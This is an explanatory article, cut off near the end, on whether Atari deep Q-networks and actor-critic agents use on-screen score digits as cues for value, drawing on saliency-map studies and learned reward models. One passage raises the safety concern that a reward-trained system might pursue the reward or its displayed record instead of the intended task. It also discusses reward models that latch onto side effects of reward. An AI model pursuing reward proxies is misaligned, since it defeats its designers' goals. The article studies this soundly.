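# On-screen score counters as value cues in Atari deep Q-networks

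## What is the on-screen score, and how does it reach a deep Q-network?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play video games from the picture on the screen. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2013 with games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Those games have since been a standard test bed for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Most Atari games print the player's score on the screen, so a network that receives the whole screen also receives the score digits. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each region of the screen affects a network's output, suggest that the network's estimates of value respond to those digits.

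It is harder to say what the digits do for the network. They may not be redundant, even though its training already uses the points, which it receives separately from the picture.

### A picture and a number

Researchers run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a software library that simulates the console. At each step, a program sends the library an action, such as "left" or "fire", and gets back a picture and a separate number, the reward. In the current version, the picture is normally the colour image that a human player would see, 210 pixels high and 160 wide, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. *Revisiting the ALE*, a 2018 paper on how to evaluate agents in these games, gives the usual definition of the reward as the player's current score minus the score one step earlier.

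In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. The first enemies are worth 20 points each, according to *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), a study of what DQNs learn. Shooting the first one changes the displayed score from 0 to 20, and the library returns a reward of 20. An experimenter can change the displayed score or the reward without changing the other, by painting over the digits while the library still returns rewards, or by setting every reward to zero while the digits keep counting.

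The displayed score can lag behind the reward even in the unmodified game. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models, not Q-networks, to predict the reward from the frames. They noticed that in Breakout the displayed score changes one step after the library returns the reward, while in Seaquest it changes at once. A Q-network that trains on the same Breakout frames gets the same delay.

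The picture also shows only part of the game's state. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) points out that the console's 1,024 bits of memory must hold the complete internal state of a game, including timers and the positions of objects. A DQN has no access to that memory, and different memory states can produce screens that look alike. The displayed score is one part of the current screen that reflects what happened earlier in the game.

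By convention, the software leaves the reward out of the image, but a system can include it. In Physical Atari, built by Javed, Modayil and colleagues, a robot works a real joystick, and a device displays both the game frame and the reward signal on a screen in front of a camera. In the ordinary set-up, the displayed score is the closest thing to a reward in the network's input.

### From the screen to the network's input

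Raw frames are large and the network has to process millions of them, so DQN shrinks each one first. Whether the score's digits are still visible afterward depends on how this is done, which differs between DeepMind's two versions of the algorithm.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) converted each frame to greyscale, reduced it to 110 by 84 pixels, and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that "roughly captures the playing area". The only reason they gave for the crop was that their code for running convolutions on a graphics processor expected square inputs. The crop removed 26 of the 110 rows, nearly a quarter of the screen's height. It probably removed the score in games such as Breakout, which print it along the top edge, but the score may have remained visible in some other games.

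The 2015 version stopped cropping the frame and shrank all of it to 84 by 84 pixels. The clearest account is a blog post, *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q-Networks on Atari 2600 Games* (2016), whose author found DeepMind's written descriptions ambiguous and worked out the steps from Nathan Sprague's open-source reimplementation. The post concludes that the 2015 method keeps the score in the frame, which it calls "a bit odd", and that the 2013 method seems to have cropped it out. Later work supports the conclusion about the 2015 method. Michaud and colleagues used its preprocessing and found the score display in their shrunken Seaquest frames, and Zahavy and colleagues drew saliency maps of score pixels for DQNs on several games. The question of what a Q-network does with the score therefore applies to the 2015 version and its descendants.

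Shrinking the frame divides the height of each score digit by 2.5 and its width by about 1.9. OCAtari, a library that lists the objects in Atari frames, gives the player's cannon in the shooting game Assault as 8 by 8 pixels and counts the score as up to six objects. If a digit is about as big as the cannon, it shrinks to roughly 4.2 by 3.2 pixels, or about 13 pixels in all. Six such digits cover about 80 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, a little over 1%. A digit 1.5 times as wide and tall would shrink to about 30 pixels.

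Three rows of pixels are too few to draw ten clear numerals. Each digit looks more like a grey smudge whose shade and shape depend on the digit, so the network can probably detect a change in the score more easily than it can read the number. The smudge is still large enough to matter. Each filter in the first layer of the 2013 network covers 8 by 8 pixels, which is enough to fit a whole shrunken digit, and the ball in Breakout is smaller than that digit.

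The network then receives the last four processed frames on which the agent chose an action, called the frame stack, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. At 60 frames a second, the oldest and newest frames in a stack are therefore a fifth of a second apart. When the score changes, the next three stacks contain both the old digits and the new ones, which shows that a point has just been scored. After that, the stacks show only the new total.

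### Clipped rewards

DQN also changes the reward. Score scales vary widely between games, and Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same learning rate for every game. During training, they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1, and left zeros unchanged. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

Clipping changes the training reward but not the score shown on the screen. The Farama Foundation's documentation says that the points for a brick in Breakout depend on its colour, yet every brick gives a training reward of 1. The gap is wider in Pacman, where Zahavy and colleagues list 1 point for an ordinary brick in the maze and 100 for an occasional bonus box. An agent that collects one of each adds 101 to the displayed score but only 2 to its training reward. Their DQN gave rather low values to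 screens on which the bonus box was visible, which they attributed to clipping.

So the displayed score differs from the running total of rewards the network trains on, because the number of points per unit of training reward varies with what the player hit.

### How the reward enters through the target

The network outputs one number for each action the joystick allows. Each number is a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted future reward after taking action a in state s, where the state is the frame stack. Discounting multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, usually 0.99, for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. At that setting, a reward 69 steps away counts for half. Each step lasts four frames, so that delay is less than five seconds of play. A Q-value therefore mostly concerns the next several seconds and has little to do with the final score.

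To train the network, the algorithm stores each step it plays as a record of four things: the stack before the action, the action, the reward, and the stack afterwards. It draws old records at random and computes for each one a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the clipped reward, s′ is the next stack, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If the game ended on that step, the target is r alone. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). In the 2015 version a second copy of the network, which the algorithm updates only now and then, supplies the Q-values inside the target, and this keeps the target from shifting with every adjustment.

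Suppose the ball hits a brick in Breakout, so r = 1, and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 4. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. If the network's previous estimate was 4.5, training raises it slightly.

The reward appears in this calculation only inside y and is never an input to the network. Once training stops, the network plays from pictures alone, so disconnecting the reward would not change its moves. Descriptions of DQN can obscure this. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) write that their agent learns "by observing image pixels and game scores only", where "game scores" means the reward signal, not the digits on the screen.

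The digits influence the network through its input, s. Training strengthens the network's reliance on whatever in the frame stack helps to predict y, and the procedure does not exclude the score. If the digits carry information about future reward, the weights can come to depend on them.

### Splitting value from advantage

Much of the interest in the displayed score goes back to Wang and colleagues' dueling network, a variant of DQN. It splits a Q-value into a state value and an advantage. The state value, V(s), is the discounted future reward expected from a state. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much higher or lower that expected reward is if the agent takes action a. On an empty road in the racing game Enduro, steering left or right makes almost no difference, so the advantages are near zero, but the state still has a value.

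A dueling network processes the frame stack with one shared set of convolutional layers and then divides into two streams. One outputs a single number for V and the other outputs a number for each action. A final step combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − mean A),

where the mean runs over all the actions. Suppose that there are three actions, that the value stream outputs 10, and that the advantage stream outputs 4, 1 and -2, with a mean of 1.

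| Action | A | A − mean A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | -2 | -3 | 7 |

Without this subtraction, the split between the value and advantage streams would be meaningless. Plain addition would give Q-values of 14, 11 and 8, but so would a value of 6 with advantages of 8, 5 and 2. Training on Q-values could not distinguish the two sets, so the network could shift any amount from one stream to the other. Subtracting the mean removes this ambiguity, because the first set then gives 13, 10 and 7, and the second gives 9, 6 and 3. However, the value stream's output is then close to V but not exactly V. An agent that always takes the best action should assign this state a value of 13, the Q-value of going left, but the stream outputs 10, the average over the three actions. Wang and colleagues accept this difference because subtracting the mean makes training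 more stable.

Unlike an ordinary DQN, a dueling network has separate value and advantage streams, and once it is trained, only the advantage stream determines which action it takes. In the table, if a higher displayed score raised the value stream's output from 10 to 15, all three Q-values would rise by 5 and "left" would still have the highest. Digits that affect only the value stream can therefore change the network's estimate of future reward without changing how it plays. During training they could still affect play indirectly, because V feeds into the targets and both streams share their early layers.

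### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses could explain why a network's estimate of future reward might respond to a record of past points. On the *reward cue* hypothesis, the network uses the digits, or a change in them, as a sign of reward. On the *progress clock* hypothesis, it uses them as a sign of how far the episode has gone, since in many games the score only goes up. On the *state feature* hypothesis, it uses them because the rules of the game make future reward depend on the score. Zahavy and colleagues had something like this in mind for Breakout, where a second wall of bricks follows the first and only the score distinguishes the two screens. More than one hypothesis can be true, and the right answer may differ from game to game.

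The question also interests people outside Atari research, who worry that a system trained by reward might come to pursue the reward, or some record of it, instead of the task the reward was meant to encourage. Michaud and colleagues illustrate a related failure in learned reward models with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on human driving learns to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is not the reason drivers brake. An Atari score somewhat resembles that light, because it goes up when reward arrives, but painting a higher number on the screen would not give the agent any reward. Unlike those reward models, a DQN trains on the emulator's real reward, so it doesn't need to infer from the digits what counts as success. Researchers can test whether it still comes to treat the digits as something worth raising, since they are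 easy to alter or hide.

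## Do value networks attend to the displayed score?

At least some value networks do, according to published saliency maps. The score digits affect the value estimates of a dueling network in Enduro, ordinary DQNs in several games, and an actor-critic agent in Ms. Pac-Man. However, the evidence is a small number of pictures, and none of these studies measured how much of the estimate depends on the digits.

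In these studies, a network "attends to" a part of the screen if changing the pixels there changes the network's output. A DQN processes every pixel of every frame, so the term describes how much a region affects the output.

### The Jacobian method

The simpler way to make a saliency map uses derivatives. After training, the weights no longer change, so the state value V(s) depends only on the pixels in the frame stack s. The derivative of V with respect to one pixel is the rate at which V changes as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. The full set of these derivatives is the gradient, ∇V(s), or the Jacobian when a function has several outputs. Wang and colleagues, who took the method from research on image classifiers, define the saliency of each pixel as the size of its derivative:

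saliency = |∇V(s)|.

The network first computes V from the frame stack. Backpropagation, normally used to work out how to adjust the weights, then gives the derivative of V with respect to each pixel. One backward pass gives all 28,224 derivatives for a stack of four 84 by 84 frames. The result is overlaid in red on the greyscale frames, so the pixels that affect V most look reddest. For the advantage stream, the advantage of the best action takes the place of V.

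Suppose V is 5 and brightening one score pixel by 0.01 raises V to 5.002. The derivative is 0.2. If the same change to a road pixel lowers V to 4.998, the derivative there is -0.2, but both pixels get a saliency of 0.2 because saliency is the absolute value of the derivative. A red patch over the score therefore doesn't show whether a higher score would raise or lower the estimate.

The method also describes only the effects of tiny changes. When a 3 turns into a 4, many pixels change at once and by a lot, so the derivatives at the 3 may be a poor guide to the value at the 4. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) argue more broadly in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that changing an image in the direction of its gradient tends to produce pictures that would never occur in the game, and that people find the resulting maps hard to interpret.

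### The perturbation method

Greydanus and colleagues instead blur one small part of the frame and record how much the output changes. They developed this method for an actor-critic agent. Its policy output gives a probability for each action, and its value output estimates the state value and helps train the policy.

They start with the current frame, X, and make a blurred copy of it. They choose a spot and mix the two pictures, so that the result is blurred near the spot and sharp everywhere else:

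X′ = (1 − M) × X + M × blur(X).

The weight M is largest at the chosen spot and fades with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. They feed X′ to the network in place of X and compare the outputs:

value saliency = ½‖V(X′) − V(X)‖²

policy saliency = ½‖π(X′) − π(X)‖²

π is the policy output's list of numbers, one for each action, and the squared double bars mean that the squared differences are added up. If blurring the ball lowers V from 10 to 9, the ball's value saliency is 0.5, and if it lowers V from 10 to 8, the saliency is 2. Squaring makes the regions with the largest effects stand out, but like the Jacobian method, it hides the direction of the change. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the blur at every fifth pixel in both directions, or 256 times for an 80 by 80 frame.

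In a frame of about that size, a score digit is only three or four pixels high. A blur centred on the score wipes out most of the number, so the map shows how much the estimate would change if the score became unreadable. It doesn't show how the estimate would differ between a score of 200 and a score of 400. The blur can also cover whatever the game prints beside the score, such as the number of lives left.

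The method blurs only the latest frame, but many actor-critic agents carry information forward from earlier frames. Such an agent could still retain the score from those frames, and its map would then understate how much the score matters. A DQN has no memory beyond its four-frame stack.

### A test with planted pixels

Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on networks they had trained to depend on a few pixels. In three games, they took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most likely action in "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. They then trained new networks to predict the expert's choices. These networks could succeed by reading the hints and ignoring the game. A control group had the same training, but its hint pixels held random values.

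After 3 million frames, all the networks played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the networks with useful hints from the controls by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly separated the two groups in all three games, and the hint pixels lit up for the networks that had learned to use them. The maps also helped 31 students who watched one network of each kind play Breakout. From plain video, 48% thought the network with useful hints had the more robust strategy, and 35% chose the control. After they saw the maps, 26% chose the network with hints and 58% the control.

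This is a helpful precedent for the score, which is also a small patch of pixels, often at the edge of the screen. It shows that the method can detect when a network relies on such a patch, and that a patch does not dominate the map merely because it is there. But the test was easy, because each hint gave away the whole answer, whereas the score is at best a partial clue to future reward. The networks also learned by copying an expert rather than from reward, and the test concerned their choice of actions. The study did not plant a known clue to value in the same way and check that the value map finds it.

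### The score in Q-networks

Wang and colleagues applied the Jacobian method to a trained dueling network playing Enduro, and they show a value map and an advantage map for each of two moments in the game. When the road ahead is empty, the value map highlights the score as well as the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map shows little response anywhere. When a car is directly in front, the advantage map highlights it.

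This is the most direct evidence on the question because the network is a Q-network with a separate value stream. It is also very limited, since Wang and colleagues describe only two moments from one game and don't report how strong the score's effect is compared with the road's.

Zahavy and colleagues found the same thing in ordinary DQNs. They computed the gradient of the network's value prediction with respect to the pixels and displayed it over score pixels in "different games". They concluded that DQN bases its estimates on these pixels and suggested training an agent that does not receive them. They became interested in the question because they suspected that reliance on the score was stopping the network from treating the second wall of bricks in Breakout like the first.

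They don't state how many games or frames they examined for this purpose, and they report no measurement. They could have reported the share of the total gradient that falls on the score, since their procedure stored gradients for the states that the network visited, and they collected 120,000 game states for their wider analysis. If the digits cover about 1% of the frame and receive 10% of the gradient, the network is ten times as sensitive to them as to an average patch of the same size. Without a number like this, a reader can see that the score has some effect but can't tell how large it is.

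### Why the score should affect V and not A

The difference between the two streams in Enduro is expected from the structure of a dueling network. A displayed score records points the player has already won, which the next move does not change. In most games, the best move is the same on two screens that differ only in their score. If the score helps predict future reward, it usually raises or lowers the expected reward of every action by about the same amount.

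Suppose that the true Q-value is the sum of two parts:

Q(s, a) = f(score) + g(s, a),

where f is the same for every action. The average over the actions is f(score) plus the average of g. The dueling network's formula subtracts the average from the advantages, so f cancels out of the advantage term and only the value stream can supply it.

Training pushes the network towards the same division. Suppose there are three actions and a high score makes the target exceed the network's estimate by 1, whichever action the agent takes. Because of the subtraction, raising one action's advantage output by 1 raises its Q-value by only 2/3 and lowers each of the other two by 1/3. Raising V by 1 raises all three Q-values by 1. Each training update pushes the outputs in proportion to these effects.

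| Action taken | Push on V | Push on A(left) | Push on A(stay) | Push on A(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2/3 | -1/3 | -1/3 |
| Stay | 1 | -1/3 | 2/3 | -1/3 |
| Right | 1 | -1/3 | -1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The updates to V add up, while the updates to the advantages cancel. The cancellation is not exact at first because an agent takes some actions more often than others. This leaves errors in some of the Q-values, which later updates correct. Wang and colleagues make the related point in favour of their design that every update changes the value stream, whereas an update in an ordinary DQN adjusts the output for only one action.

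The argument fails if the score changes which action is best. For example, a player who is ahead might sensibly take fewer risks, and the score would then belong in the advantage stream as well.

The argument also helps interpret Zahavy and colleagues' maps. An ordinary DQN outputs only Q-values, but most of a Q-value is common to all the actions. In a Q-network trained on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best by about 0.04 on average, less than 0.3% of the average state value of about 15. A gradient map of a DQN's highest Q-value is therefore probably close to a map of V, and score pixels that are bright in it may not influence the agent's moves.

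The policy output of an actor-critic agent behaves similarly. The network produces a number for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5.

Greydanus and colleagues compute policy saliency from the logits, which gave them sharper maps. If blurring the score moved the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5, the formula would give a saliency of 37.5, although the agent would play as before. A policy map based on logits can therefore show high saliency at the score even when the score has no effect on the policy.

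### Ms. Pac-Man and Pong

The most striking example of a value estimate that depends on the score comes from an actor-critic agent. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) uses the perturbation method to compare two agents in Ms. Pac-Man. In one of them, a baseline without memory that computes the policy and the value directly from its input, policy saliency lay around Pac-Man and value saliency lay mostly on the score. The policy maps compare probabilities rather than logits, so they would not show a change that shifted the logits of all actions equally.

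The other agent's network had a built-in attention mechanism. This mechanism divides the screen into a 27 by 20 grid, and each of its four attention heads assigns the grid locations weights that add up to 1. The rest of the network receives only a weighted sum over the grid from each head, so a location with almost no weight can contribute very little. This agent's policy saliency was also around Pac-Man, but its value saliency followed the paths Pac-Man might take through the maze.

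The agents differed in too many ways to conclude that a network stops relying on the score once it learns to plan ahead. The attention agent did play better, and its human-normalized score in Ms. Pac-Man was more than twice the baseline's. But it also had a memory, so blurring the score in a single frame may not have removed its information about the score. It also received the previous reward as an input, which the baseline apparently did not, and an agent that gets the reward directly has less need to infer it from the screen.

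Mott and colleagues illustrate this comparison with four maps of a single frame and report no measurements from it. Elsewhere they write that in most Atari games their attention agent attends to the player, enemies, power-ups and the score, which they describe as important for calculating value. In a sequence of ten frames from Enduro, one attention head mostly follows the player's car and the score. The agent therefore seems to use the score in Enduro, although its value map ignored it in Ms. Pac-Man.

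The Ms. Pac-Man result probably carries over partly to Q-networks. Mott and colleagues clipped rewards to between -1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, as DQN does, so the value output estimates a similar quantity. However, an actor-critic agent trains that output to predict the rewards of its current policy, while a DQN trains towards the value of the best available action. Their baseline network was also deeper than a DQN.

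In a more recent example, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an existing actor-critic agent with a memory to demonstrate Atari games to other networks. It won Pong by an average of almost 21 points, the largest possible margin. They made perturbation maps for both of the agent's outputs to find out which parts of the screen it used, and report that in Pong it was "constantly checking the score board" and the position of the opponent's paddle. They argue that neither is necessary for winning because the computer opponent plays by the same fixed rule whatever the score. They used such maps to decide which parts of the screen to hide from the networks that learned from the demonstrations.

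Li and colleagues print a single Pong frame, without measurements, and label it as a map of the agent's policy. The scoreboard lights up in it, which seems to conflict with the argument that the score should affect value but not the choice of action. If they compared logits, as Greydanus and colleagues did, the scoreboard could have lit up because of a shift common to all the actions, which would not change the policy. Or the policy may depend on the score through some accident of training. A map of the action probabilities would help decide between these explanations.

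Greydanus and colleagues' own Pong agent, by contrast, attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and to the ball after it had hit a winning shot. They don't mention the score, but they cropped each frame to an 80 by 80 square of the game area and don't report whether the digits remained visible. Their maps of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders therefore aren't evidence for or against attention to the score.

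### The discount factor and human gaze

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) offer a clue about when the score becomes important. They trained agents on six games with different discount factors, using PPO, another actor-critic algorithm. A reward loses half its weight after about 7 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, 69 with the usual 0.99, and 6,900 with 0.9999.

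In Breakout, the agents with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball. Above 0.9, they also attended to a region at the top of the screen, which the appendix describes as the score and the main text as the number of lives. Breakout displays both there, and a blur several pixels wide may not separate them cleanly. Either way, the agents attended to the status display when distant rewards counted for more. The same thing happened in Seaquest with the oxygen gauge, which shows how long the submarine can stay under water.

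These are policy maps based on logits, so they may include some shifts that don't affect play. Guo and colleagues illustrate the Breakout result with one frame. They measured other things on 100 frames from each game, but they give no separate figure for the score. Their result still suggests that a DQN with the usual discount factor has a long enough horizon for a status display to be useful.

Guo and colleagues also compared the agents with people. Their data came from eye trackers that recorded expert players while the game advanced almost frame by frame, which gave the players time to look around. They used these recordings to train a network to predict where a person would look in each frame. In Breakout, the predicted gaze falls on the ball and the paddle. They write that people rarely look at objects that matter only in the long run, because a player can glance at such an object occasionally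 and remember it. A DQN would have to read the score again from each frame stack, so human gaze is a poor standard for deciding whether a network's attention to the score is a mistake.

Guo and colleagues found that the agents' saliency maps had a correlation of 0.17 with predicted human gaze before training and 0.32 after. They attribute the initial correlation to the untrained networks' sensitivity to simple visual features. Score digits often stand out sharply from their background, so some of their saliency could come from contrast alone. The value maps that highlight the score come without maps of the same network before training, so they don't show how much of the effect the network learned.

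### Maps in which the score does not stand out

Some value maps do not highlight the score. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) gave an actor-critic agent separate attention masks for its policy and its value. Each mask assigns every location a number between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies its internal features by these numbers before computing the output.

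The value masks covered the remaining dots in Ms. Pac-Man, the remaining invaders in Space Invaders and the oxygen gauge in Seaquest. As the dots and invaders disappeared, the highlighted area shrank and the estimated value fell. Itaya and colleagues do not mention the score in any of these games. They discuss selected frames from the three games and show value masks for three more, but they do not measure how much attention any object received. They do not report whether the score was still visible after they reduced the screen to 80 by 80 pixels, so their results are only a possible counterexample to the idea that value networks attend to the score.

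An experiment in Seaquest showed that a status display can steer an agent. A full oxygen gauge was pasted into the picture as the submarine was about to go up for air. The submarine kept rising for two of the published frames and then went back down. By then, the value mask covered the whole gauge.

Their Ms. Pac-Man agent and Mott and colleagues' baseline may get similar information in different ways. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a dot, the dot disappears and the score rises, so both the remaining dots and the score reflect how much of the maze is left. The score is therefore less useful to a network that estimates value from the dots.

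## Do the digits tell the network that it has been rewarded?

In Seaquest, a jump in the displayed score means the library has just returned a reward. This does little to help a network estimate value, because value counts only future reward. The reward cue hypothesis fits learned reward models much better, since they have to output the reward a step has just earned. One such model came to depend on the score display in Seaquest, and several research groups black out the score before training reward models on Atari games.

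### Points already won are not part of the value

Call the clipped rewards on the coming steps r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The value of a state is then

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The sum begins with the next reward. Two states with the same prospects have the same value, whether the display reads 20 or 20,000.

Suppose that a submarine in Seaquest is certain to hit one enemy on the next step and another on the 18th, and will score nothing else. With γ = 0.99,

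V = 1 + 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 1.84.

After the first hit, the remaining reward is on the 17th step, so V = 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85. The displayed score has gone up by 20, but the value has gone down by about 1.

| Moment | Displayed score | Rewards still to come | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first hit | 0 | on steps 1 and 18 | 1.84 |
| Just after it | 20 | on step 17 | 0.85 |
| 16 steps later | 20 | on step 1 | 1.00 |
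| After the second hit | 40 | none | 0 |

Between the two hits, the displayed score stays the same while the value rises from 0.85 to 1. At each hit, the score increases and the value falls.

This is not a quirk of the numbers. If a game is fully predictable, V(s) = r + γV(s′), and so

V(s′) = (V(s) − r) / γ.

With a reward of 1, V(s′) can exceed V(s) only if V(s) is above 100. Clipped rewards can't produce such a value, because a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. So in a predictable game, a positive reward never raises the value. The same is true of the value output of an actor-critic agent with the same clipping and discount factor.

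When outcomes are partly random, the equation holds only on average. The value can then rise after a reward if receiving it also indicates that later rewards will be higher than expected.

### Why training would remove a bonus for new digits

A Q-network might still wrongly learn to add 1 to its estimate whenever the frame stack shows the score changing. Just after the first hit in the example, it would then output 1.85 instead of 0.85. This would count the same reward twice, once as the r in the target for the previous step and again in the estimate for the new state.

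The error would show up quickly, because only three successive stacks show the change. The network's estimate for the third stack would be about 1.87. No reward arrives on that step, so the target is 0.99 times the estimate for the fourth stack, which has no bonus. That makes the target about 0.87, and training would pull the third stack's estimate down by 1. The second stack's estimate would fall next, because its target depends on the third's, and then the first stack's estimate would fall.

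A Q-network also cannot use a change in the digits to predict a reward that is about to arrive, because it has to make the prediction from the stack of frames before the action takes effect, when the score still shows the old total. To predict a hit in Seaquest, it needs the positions of the torpedo and the enemy.

This argument concerns correct estimates. A trained network can be wrong in states it rarely visits, and a few bright pixels may affect its output for no good reason. But training on plenty of ordinary play would give a DQN no lasting incentive to treat new digits as reward in themselves. Whether it might come to pursue a higher score as a goal is a separate question.

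### When a recent rise helps

A recent rise in the score helps predict future reward if points come in runs. Suppose a game spends half its time in busy phases, when the player scores on one step in 5, and half in quiet phases, when the player scores on one step in 50. A frame stack spans three steps, so it shows at least one change in the digits 49% of the time in a busy phase and 6% of the time in a quiet one.

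The chance that the game is in a busy phase is therefore 89% if the score changes within the stack the network receives, and 35% if it doesn't. If the phase lasts for another 20 steps, the expected reward over those steps, ignoring discounting, is 3.6 after a change and 1.7 otherwise. The network should therefore raise its estimate when it detects new digits, even though those points have already been scored.

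Enduro may be such a game. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write that its points arrive continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed. A rapidly changing counter would then indicate a fast car, which will probably keep earning points for a while. This could explain why the score is bright in Wang and colleagues' Enduro value map, although they did not test it. The map could also have other causes, and the network can also estimate the car's speed from the movement of the road.

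The digits help only to the extent that the rest of the picture leaves the phase of the game unclear. In Breakout, a player who opens a tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it, where the ball hits one brick after another. The score climbs rapidly, but the ball's position already explains the climb, so a network that can locate the ball gains little from the digits.

### What clipping does to the match

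The display is an inexact record even of past reward. A DQN's reward for a step covers all four frames of the action. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016), which follows DQN's conventions, describes summing the rewards from the four frames and then clipping the total. If a player scores two 20-point hits within those four frames, the display goes up by 40, but the training reward is 1, the same as for a single hit.

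The size of a score jump can also carry information unrelated to the training reward. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, notes that the upper bricks in Breakout are worth more points and make the ball rebound faster. A larger jump therefore means that the ball has probably sped up, which could matter for the next few seconds. Here too, the frame stack is a more direct clue because it shows how far the ball has moved.

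In some games, the digits can rise when the agent receives a negative reward. Kim found that the clipped rewards were only 0 and 1 in 24 of 26 Atari games, while Pong and Boxing also produced -1. Pong displays a score for each player, and the agent's reward is -1 when the opponent's score goes up. A network that used the display as a reward cue would have to distinguish the two players' scores.

In most games, a change in the digits is a fairly good sign that some reward has arrived, but the number of points is a poor guide to the size of the reward. Both facts matter a great deal to a network that has to output the reward itself, but they are of little use to one that estimates future reward.

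### A reward model that watched the score

A learned reward model can get the reward almost directly from the digits. If its input shows the scores before and after a step, it only has to subtract the earlier score from the later one. If rewards are always 0 or 1, it can detect that the digits changed without recognizing them.

Michaud and colleagues found a model that seems to have learned to detect reward from the digits. They had an expert policy play Seaquest and Breakout, and used the emulator's reward to label each step 1 if the player scored and 0 otherwise. They then trained a convolutional network by regression to predict the label from the frame stack at the end of the step. This was easier than learning from people, whose judgments are noisy, so they expected unusually accurate models.

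Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method was applied to the predicted reward to find out which parts of the screen the models used. In Seaquest, the score display affected the prediction most consistently. In Breakout, the ball did, although that game also displays a score.

Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that Breakout displays the new score one step late. When the ball hits a brick, the model should output 1 for a stack in which the digits have not changed. The new digits appear one step later, when the correct output is usually 0 again. A model that relied on the digits would therefore detect each reward one step late, whereas the ball's position and direction are informative when the reward occurs. Seaquest has no such lag. The explanation fits both results, but they did not test it directly, for example by delaying the Seaquest display by one step.

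To test whether the models needed the digits, models that had trained with the score visible were run on frames without it. The Breakout model still output 0 or 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became far noisier. This is better evidence than the saliency maps alone, because the whole display was removed rather than partly blurred. However, the results are presented as plots of predicted reward over time, with no error rate.

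They then used the models' outputs as the reward for new agents, which they trained with PPO for 10 million steps. The agents' average returns, measured with the emulator's true reward, were:

| Game | Score visible | Score removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 712 | 540 | -24% |
| Breakout | 141.9 | 90.1 | -37% |

It is doubtful that a damaged reward model explains the lower return in Seaquest, because the return fell by more in Breakout, where the reward model's output had not changed. Removing the score also removed it from the frames that the agent used to choose its actions, and agents trained on the true reward did worse without the score too. Michaud and colleagues give one figure for each condition, with no number of runs or measure of spread, so some of the differences may be chance.

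The Seaquest agent still learned something from a noisy reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that large changes in a reward function can leave the best behaviour the same. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the two best states may change it completely. Saliency maps and plots of predicted rewards treat all changes in output alike, so they can't show how much an agent's play will suffer.

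The same study found a similar result in a simpler setting, a small grid world with no scoreboard. The agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which hid the block from view. The reward model learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, so it relied on a consequence of earning the reward, much as the Seaquest model relied on the digits. With two goal blocks on the grid, the model's output was close to 0 when the agent reached one, because the other was still visible. Yet agents trained on this faulty reward in the two-goal world did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

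The Seaquest reward model used the same frame size and stacking as the 2015 DQN, so its result suggests that a convolutional network can detect a change in the shrunken digits. It does not show that detecting the change would help a Q-network. The reward model uses the frames at the end of a step to identify a reward that has already arrived, while a Q-network uses the frames at the start to estimate the rewards that will follow.

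### Why researchers black out the score

Michaud and colleagues recommended removing the score when testing reward-learning algorithms on Atari. Others had already been doing so for several years, going back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that study, agents trained without the game's reward. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in which the agent did better, and a reward model learned from their choices. An actor-critic agent, A2C, trained on the reward model's output.

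The model gives each step of a clip a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

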